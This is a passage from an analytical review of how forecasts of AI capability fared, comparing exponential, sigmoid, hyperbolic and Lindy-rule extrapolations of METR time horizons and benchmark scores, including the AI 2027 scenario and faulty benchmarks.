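The Opus 4.6 result alone would not rule out every such ceiling. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Most of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The Mythos Preview result makes a ceiling of 7 hours much harder to defend.

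Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which splits capability into a base part and a reasoning part, each improving at its own rate, and multiplies the two. They prove that when S-curves take off one after another, their product rises steeply until the last has taken off, then stays within a factor of four of its maximum. The predicted plateau therefore holds only if nothing, such as a new training method, adds another S-curve to the product. Until about July 2026, this model's projections were similar to those of METR's exponential, so the February and May results could not distinguish between the two.

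Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. In the later version, a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, they repeat this and also call for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The paper's abstract still places the inflection point in the past and doesn't mention Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. METR's exponential also turned out to be inaccurate, so the sigmoid's failure does not refute their claim that the exponential forecasts are fragile.

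*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that the first model released after the analysis landed well off the fitted curve. It also cites two older cases. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would stop accelerating, but both trends continued. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. They do show that knowing growth must eventually end is little help in predicting when.

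### The seven-month doubling time

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* described the trend as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the later estimates, the original paper's case for faster growth rested on only six data points.

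The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and compares the results with METR's later measurements. Both extrapolations start from 60 minutes, METR's estimate for that model on the enlarged set of tasks. The measured values come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model and release date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
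|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 2.6 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |

The seven-month forecast falls below the interval for all three models, while the four-month forecast falls inside it each time. Within a year, the forecast at the headline rate was too low by a factor of almost four. The starting value is also uncertain (95% interval: 32 to 106 minutes), but the seven-month curve would have to start above 100 minutes to reach the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

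METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original paper, estimates that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after publication. A seven-month doubling time would have produced a factor of 2.4. The sixfold rise implies a doubling time of about three and a half months, which *METR Time Horizons* also gives for recent models. *Time horizon limitations* also warns that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

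Both forecasts are exponentials, but one is fitted to all the data since 2019 and the other only to the most recent models. In this case, the choice of fitting window mattered more than switching to a moderately faster-growing curve would have. The later success of the faster rate doesn't mean the evidence favoured it in March 2025, when a forecaster had six years of data for the slower rate and six data points for the faster one.

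Re-estimating the doubling time from the full record would not have shown that the extrapolation missed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the original and enlarged task suites. Dror Poleg charts METR's results for 26 models and gives later values from its results file.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite, January 2026 | Results file for 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 188 days |
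| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 129 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | not given |

The doubling time estimated over the whole period has hardly changed, because a line fitted to seven years of data responds slowly to a change near the end. Suppose models appear at even intervals for seven years, and the horizon doubles every seven months for the first five years and every four months after that. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the horizons gives a doubling time of about six months. Someone who checked only the long-run estimate would conclude that the forecast had done well, even though its predictions for individual models were several times too low.

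The estimates since 2019 for the enlarged suite also reuse METR's original values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models METR had not run on the new tasks. METR reports that a straight line fits the combined series slightly less well than it fit the original series, as we would expect if growth had sped up.

The faster rate since 2024 may overstate how much capability growth has sped up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so much of the growth in 2024 took place below 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a longer horizon requires little extra capability in that range. But this can't explain the misses in the table above, because those forecasts start at 60 minutes, where difficulty is nearly linear in the logarithm of human time.

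### A level forecast for 2030

A related forecast was tested sooner. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 the same researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. It also cites an estimate of 30 minutes by the UK's AI Security Institute, based on mathematics alone.

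Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks alone put that length at 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the saturated benchmarks instead lowered it to 9 minutes.

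All three figures exceed the 7 minutes predicted for 2028, so that forecast was too low whichever figure is used. Whether Astra also reached the level predicted for 2030 depends on how many imaginary benchmarks the researchers add and how long their tasks are. The median estimate is 1.1 hours with one added benchmark of 2-hour tasks, and 16 minutes with 20 added benchmarks whose task lengths start at 2 hours.

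### Percentage scores for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a command line. They used a method based on Elo ratings. It came second in accuracy to PC-1 in their backtest, but they chose it because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models.

They made one forecast for a simple agent and one for the best agent anyone had built. The simple agent had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages. When they wrote, the simple agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62%. The other two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, and RE-Bench, which uses a scale where 1 is the score of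 a human expert.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agent | Results by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 74% with a minimal agent; 81% reported by a developer |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 76.5% with ten attempts per task |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | No directly comparable score |

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in December. The forecast for the best agent was therefore about 6 points too high, within the method's typical backtest error of 9.5 points. The benchmark's maintainers also run every model with their own minimal agent, and Opus 4.5 solved about 74% with it. The forecast for a similar but not identical agent was 54%, about 20 points lower.

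The two errors have opposite signs because the gap between simple and elaborate agents shrank from 29 points to about 7 instead of growing to 33, as forecast. A likely reason is that developers began training models directly for this kind of work, which left less for an elaborate agent design to add. The backtest could not have revealed this problem because it used question-and-answer benchmarks on which models don't act as agents.

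In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% on Cybench. It counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which gives a higher score than allowing only one attempt. The result suggests that the 66% forecast was too low but doesn't establish by how much.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because METR published the share of attempts in which Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 passed each task, whereas the forecast of 0.73 is for an average score on a continuous scale. A model that narrowly fails every attempt has a pass rate of zero but may still have a high average score. Pimpale and colleagues expected scores to reach the expert level of 1 around December 2026, but their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, is so wide that hardly any result could contradict it.

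They had warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, and that progress might be faster than they forecast. The simple-agent result and the probable miss on Cybench fit that warning, but the result for the best agent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't.

### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters also tended to underestimate progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. Their median forecasts were 12.7% on the competition problems of MATH and 57.1% on the exam questions of MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters were fairly close on MMLU, but on MATH they predicted only a small part of the rise from about 7% the year before. Steinhardt had the exercise repeated for later years, so that each set of forecasts could start from the latest scores.

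The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts on AI. The panel's median forecast for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, although one model had already scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. A score on one set can differ from the final score, particularly if the set contains few hard problems. But the median forecast was less than half of the existing score, which suggests that some experts didn't know about that score or didn't expect it to hold up on other problems.

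*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, revisits forecasts its author made on 14 January 2026 for the rest of that year. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Although the author knew the latest results when making the forecasts, a month later they already considered the software forecasts much too conservative.

We can't tell from these cases whether people or curves give better forecasts, because the cases concern different benchmarks and dates. A fair comparison would need forecasts of the same scores from a panel and from several extrapolation methods, all based on the same starting data.

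### When the test itself is faulty

A forecast of a benchmark score can fail because the benchmark is faulty, even if the forecaster is right about capability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If these tests rejected every correct solution, an otherwise perfect model would score 84%, below the 87% forecast for the best agent.

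Pimpale and colleagues had set the ceiling of their S-curve at 100%. A lower ceiling would have lowered the forecast and possibly removed most of its 6-point error. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Because some of the benchmark's faults raise scores and others lower them, nobody can tell from the final score how accurate the forecast of programming ability was.

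In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the faulty original version of FrontierMath with a corrected one, whose hardest tier has 43 problems instead of 50. Anyone who forecast a percentage score on the original now has to decide which version to check the forecast against. The corrected version measures mathematical ability better, but the forecaster extrapolated from scores on the original.

Time horizons have no answer key of this kind, but they depend on which tasks METR includes and how long people need for them. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because an estimate that is too high moves a task toward the top of the list. METR's attempt to correct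 for this lowers the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Results on very short tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that March.

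Each of these changes alone leaves Opus 4.6 at roughly 5 hours or more, above the 3.1 hours that the seven-month trend predicts. The changes matter much more for choosing between a four-month doubling time and a faster one, since 7 and 12 hours are both plausible values. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added Mythos Preview, so the most recent result in the series can rule out a low ceiling but can't measure the growth rate.

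### Several forecasts, few independent tests

Almost all the forecasts here were too low, with the best-agent forecast for SWE-bench Verified as the clear exception. They are not all separate tests, because some depend on the same model's results. Opus 4.5 provides both the record score on SWE-bench Verified and the first row of the time-horizon table. Opus 4.6 accounts for the sigmoid's failure, the seven-month trend's largest miss and probably much of the METR employee's change of mind. All three would look different if Anthropic had released a weaker model that February.

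Kwa and colleagues and Pimpale and colleagues both published in early 2025, using data mostly from before reasoning models. The change in training that produced those models could make both sets of forecasts fail together, however many benchmarks they covered and even where the releases differ. The forecasts for MATH in 2022 are the only ones in this group that were tested before the change.

Raising every new forecast, or adopting the shorter fitting window that would have worked in 2025, assumes that the next change will resemble the last one. If growth in spending or computing power slowed, forecasts based on a four-month doubling time would overshoot on many benchmarks in the same year, and the seven-month trend would do better on all of them.

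## How forecasters choose a trend in practice

In published forecasts of AI progress, forecasters rarely choose a method by comparing alternatives on many past series. Most study a single series, usually METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and argue for a particular scale, fitting window and curve. Each argument relies on an assumption about how progress behaves, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a forecaster needs such an assumption.

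### Choosing a scale

A forecaster who extends a straight line assumes that equal steps on the chosen scale take equal time. On raw percentages, going from 50% to 60% would take as long as going from 90% to 100%. On the logit scale, a straight line means that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor per unit of time. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, so it would take as long as going from 90% to 93.1%. On the log scale for time horizons, every doubling would take equally long, whether from one minute to two or from one week to two.

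The scale also affects how large the gain from a single release looks. METR's estimate rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In hours, that gain is about 1.5 times the entire Opus 4.5 estimate. On the log scale, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

Some critics argue that no existing scale can show which description is right, because none has meaningful intervals. A student who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The ECI has the same problem, since its intervals come from the logistic formula that converts scores into capability. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Another S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. If every benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores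 would determine only the order of the models.

This objection is stronger against claims about capability than against forecasts of a measure. A forecaster can predict next year's ECI if the index keeps rising in a straight line, even if 10 points don't always represent the same amount of ability. But the claim that AI capability sped up in 2024 depends on 10 points representing the same amount throughout. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks, so they separate similar models more sharply. METR's suite combines single-step tasks of under a minute with longer projects, which may also separate models more sharply. Steady improvement could then look like an acceleration on both measures. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the change in 2024, but it is another reason not to count the two measures as independent confirmations.

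Forecasts can also look different only because they use different scales. *how to game the metr plot* suggests that the time horizon may add little information to plain benchmark accuracy. METR gives every model the same tasks, so the share a model solves nearly determines its horizon, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. An exponential forecast of the horizon is therefore close to a linear forecast of the score on METR's tasks. The post also notes that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that leading models had reached in 2025.

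The success rate that defines the horizon makes little difference to its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Replacing the fixed success rate with a comparison to humans can change the growth rate much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

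The geometry of the success curves can explain the difference. Suppose success falls with task length *t* along one logistic curve for the model and another for people, with 50% horizons h_A and h_H and slopes β_A and β_H. The curves cross where

β_A (ln h_A − ln t) = β_H (ln h_H − ln t),

which gives

ln t = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H).

If the slopes and the human curve stay fixed, any rise in ln h_A moves the crossing point by β_A/(β_A − β_H) times as much. If the human slope is 72% of the model's, this factor is 3.6, enough to shorten 6.8 months to 1.9. At 90%, it would be 10. A forecaster who extends this measure therefore relies on a small difference between two estimated slopes.

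### Choosing a fitting window

The choice of fitting window can matter as much as the choice of curve, as the misses of the seven-month forecast showed. The table applies METR's three doubling times from January 2026 to a horizon of 12 hours. With a doubling time of *d* days, the horizon after one year is 12 × 2^(365/d) hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 167 hours, a working month |
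|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 11 months |

All three forecasts are exponential, but the highest is almost five times the lowest. The uncertainty within one window is smaller. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 58 to 128 hours after a year. A forecaster who reports only that interval leaves out the uncertainty about the start date.

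Fitting a trend to data from 2019 onward assumes that one growth rate has applied the whole time, while fitting from 2024 onward assumes that the rate changed around then and has been constant since. The later start also leaves fewer models to estimate the rate from. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues already had some evidence of a change, because o3 lay further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They still used the full series for their headline forecast, which was that models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

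The choice of tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that the time estimates for SWE-bench's easier problems may be too short, which would make the horizon appear to grow faster than it did. METR attributes the faster growth in its January figures largely to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

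A forecaster can also defend a choice of window by explaining what caused the faster growth. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning uses 2% of a developer's computing power, increasing that amount tenfold raises the total by only 18%. If it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times the original total. The argument assumes that the extra computing power, rather than better training methods, produced most of the recent gains. Unlike a fitted line, it gives forecasters a reason to expect the rate to change and an indicator to watch, which is reinforcement learning's share of computing power.

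### METR's case for an exponential

Kwa and colleagues chose a straight line on the log scale because it fitted well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They thought a more flexible curve would probably overfit because they had so few models, and they saw no way to predict a plateau from the data.

The high R² is weaker evidence for a constant growth rate than it looks. In an earlier example, the horizon doubled every seven months for five years and then every four months for two years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of that series has an R² of 0.99, even though the growth rate rose by 75%. When a series covers a dozen doublings, almost any steadily rising curve stays close to a straight line relative to the total rise.

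Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time won't change if the error is the same factor for all models. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast dates would be only 3.3 doublings later, or about 23 months at 207 days per doubling. An error that grows with capability, however, would change the slope.

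METR's March 2026 study of modelling assumptions gives a reason to worry about such errors. It kept the same data but tried 11 alternatives to the curve that relates success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the time horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and generally affected other models less. If Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.8 while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stays at 60 minutes, the doubling time between the two releases lengthens from 3.2 to 3.8 months.

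METR also tested how well each curve predicted families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy, then improved on that curve by using a more flexible relation between human time and difficulty. They don't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially. They estimate the horizons without using release dates, so their model doesn't impose the pattern over time.

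According to METR, task selection adds more uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, often a factor of two in either direction. The March study makes the size of recent growth less certain, but it doesn't compare an exponential with any other trend over time.

### The dispute over hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic curves have an obvious appeal in AI forecasting because they describe a feedback loop. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, capability *A* might grow according to

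dA/dt = cA^(1+ε).

With ε = 0 this is exponential growth. With any positive ε, *A* becomes infinite after a time of 1/(εcA₀^ε), where A₀ is the starting value. If capability is now growing at a rate of 100% a year, *A* becomes infinite in two years when ε is 0.5 and in ten years when ε is 0.1, so small differences in the strength of the feedback move the date by years.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their work. The paper also discusses a recent model by Chan and colleagues in which automated AI research can produce the same kind of curve. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down and don't predict that it will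 happen.

In 2025 an analyst claimed online that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons better than an exponential, with about a sixth of the squared error. But the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the raw scale. That favoured the hyperbola, because only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimize raw errors. When another analyst fitted the exponential to the raw horizons too, its squared error was about half that of the hyperbola. The hyperbola also did worse on the log scale. The first analyst accepted the correction.

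The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not show that the trend was exponential. A double exponential fitted the same data almost as well and implied much faster growth. An S-curve, which has an extra parameter, fitted slightly better and implied much slower growth.

*Think Fast* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that answer without written reasoning. The exponential had an R² of 0.87, the hyperbola 0.82 and the straight line 0.46. The paper chose the exponential partly because it gives a single doubling time and partly because it was more stable. The date at which the hyperbola became infinite varied widely when the curves were refitted to resampled data. Those are good reasons for reporting an exponential, but they concern what the data can estimate and don't rule out a feedback loop too weak to detect in a series this short.

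### Curves chosen for causal reasons

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasters behind it estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. They gave roughly 40% probability to time horizons rising exponentially and another 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

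They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The time needed for *n* doublings on the faster curve is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

However large *n* is, this never exceeds 45 months. Solving for the horizon after *t* months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which is a hyperbolic curve raised to a power.

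| Months after the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The forecasters' main causal argument was that long tasks need few skills that medium-length tasks don't. Someone who can manage a one-month project may find a two-month project only slightly harder, while going from one day to two is a larger step. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one working month to two takes about 37% less time than going from one working day to two. They also pointed to the faster growth since 2024, and argued that an AI with fully general abilities might have no limit on the length of task it could do. They added a separate speed-up to both curves for AI systems that help with AI research.

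Within months, a critic objected in detail that none of these arguments supports this particular curve. Faster growth since 2024 is equally compatible with a new, steeper exponential. The curve also becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so even a starting horizon of one nanosecond would reach any target by then. The critic fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data. They were nearly indistinguishable on past models, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached a horizon of a few months.

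The critique also applied the formula for faster AI research to past years. The formula implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of only 3% to 30% from AI assistance. This test is useful for any causal model because forecasters can check the mechanism against the past without waiting for new scores.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, acknowledged several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and argued that a forecast should include a best guess for every factor that matters, even when the data can't determine it. They also challenged critics to offer a better model. Lifland's revised version treated the 10% reduction as uncertain and moved the median arrival of superhuman coders in his preferred model to 2030.

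The evidence so far is too weak to choose between the two curves. For February 2026, ten months after publication, the exponential gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and the faster curve gives 78 minutes, before any adjustment for faster research. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, but its uncertainty is far larger than the gap between the curves. The critique is right that the data didn't favour the faster curve, but the data didn't rule it out either. A forecaster who gives the faster curve a 40% probability is relying almost entirely on the argument about skills.

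A causal argument can also support a slowdown. But *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), the paper behind the failed sigmoid forecast, predicts a plateau only if there is no new breakthrough, and it is hard to estimate the chance of one from data on past horizons.

### The Lindy rule

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander proposes that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend default to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expects it to last another seven years, and he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

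The figure follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Let *u* be the fraction of its total duration that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the trend is *a* years old, its total duration is a/u. It lasts at least *s* more years if a/u is at least a + s, that is, if *u* is at most a/(a + s). The probability of this is a/(a + s), so

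chance of ending within s years = s/(a + s).

With *a* = 7 and *s* = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The distribution of total durations is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

Under this distribution, the median remaining time is seven years, but the mean is infinite because very long durations are too probable for it to converge. If we take "on average" literally and require the mean remaining time to be seven years, the exponent must be 2. The chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. The choice of start date affects this chance even more than the choice between median and mean.

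| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years, if the median remaining time equals the age | Ends within two years, if the mean does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, rise of deep learning | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's other date | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the break that Ho and colleagues estimated | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

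As Alexander states the rule, a trend's age starts from the last time the trend changed shape. If growth sped up in 2024, the relevant age is two years, and a change within the next two is as likely as not. Anyone who uses the 2019 date has to argue that the acceleration was part of the same trend. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, which could be another acceleration.

The assumption that forecasters view a trend at a random point in its life is doubtful for AI benchmarks, because they pay attention to a trend once it has become impressive, which may tend to happen early or late. Alexander recommends understanding the process wherever possible, and uses the rule mainly against people who predict an imminent plateau without giving a mechanism. The exact percentage matters little for that purpose, since even 50% falls well short of confidence that the trend is about to end.

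### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

All these methods start from scores that have begun to rise. But many economically important tasks, such as most remote jobs, have either no good benchmark or one on which current systems do very poorly. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI newsletter), Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for the rest.

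Erdil's evidence is a series of confident descriptions of AI that later systems made obsolete. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected computers to be productive only where a programmer could specify the rules. Economists later described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, which suited the systems of the mid-2010s. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities left out programming and question answering, two of the main uses of AI less than ten years later. These failures are hand-picked, like Alexander's examples of failed S-curves, but they illustrate how new abilities can make a description of AI obsolete. A backtest on existing benchmarks can't capture this, because nobody builds a long series of scores for an ability no system has.

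Erdil proposes estimating the difficulty of such tasks from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds until age 30, and training a leading AI model already takes more than that. AI developers still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce one, and that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He then treats every power of ten between the current total and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the amount required.

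If the current total is 10³⁰ and grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure is probably well above 10%, because developers have options that evolution lacked.

The 20% depends on a choice of scale, just as an extrapolation does. If every *amount* of computing power up to 10⁴⁵ were equally likely, instead of every power of ten, the chance of success by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. Giving each power of ten equal weight is more sensible when the quantity's size is so uncertain, but that choice is a judgment. First-principles reasoning can be applied to tasks that have no past scores, but it requires assumptions that are even harder to test.

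### Forecasters who decline to choose

Some forecasters conclude that they can't justify any single trend. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book on the dangers of AI, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But it argues that nobody knows which value on the line corresponds to the abilities that matter, so even a correct forecast of the measure leaves open when smarter-than-human AI will be built. This objection is weaker when someone needs the score itself, for example to predict when a test will become too easy.

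Averaging is another way to avoid choosing, and the evidence from other fields is mostly favourable. But the forecaster also has to choose a scale for the average. The one-year forecasts from METR's three fitting windows were 43, 83 and 209 hours. Their ordinary mean is 112 hours, while averaging the logarithms gives 91. The difference becomes extreme if one of the curves is hyperbolic, and the ordinary mean becomes infinite when that curve does, even if the forecaster gives the curve a weight of only 1%. The AI Futures Project avoided this by simulating many futures and reporting the range of arrival dates. The median date is finite as long as more than half of the simulated futures reach the target.

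A forecaster can also keep one trend and widen the interval around it to cover changes of trend as well as noise around the fitted line. The width depends on how often the forecaster expects such changes. Past series can help to estimate this, as they did for technology costs, but only if AI benchmark trends change about as often as the trends in those series. Without such a record, a wider interval is less likely to miss the outcome but may be too broad to guide a decision.

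Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend comparing several imperfect signals instead of relying on one. Their review for RAND, a research organisation, covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they regard this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method alone.

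Agreement between forecasting methods is stronger evidence when the methods are independent. Survey respondents and market traders can read the same METR chart, so their forecasts may agree because they rely on the same measurement. If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the three provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent methods. A more useful check compares trends with different causes. Investment and chip production affect how much computing power developers will have, and a forecaster can measure both without running a model on a benchmark. If a time-horizon forecast depends on computing power growing tenfold in a year but planned data centres allow only threefold growth, the trend will slow unless something else, such as better training methods, makes up the difference.

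Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several scenarios and to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. One example is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. In METR's terms, that might be a horizon of about 100 hours. Depending on which of the three fitting windows is used, the trend reaches that horizon between 9 and 20 months after a 12-hour horizon. A planner who sets such a trigger doesn't have to choose a window in advance, but does need tests long enough to detect when a model has reached the trigger.
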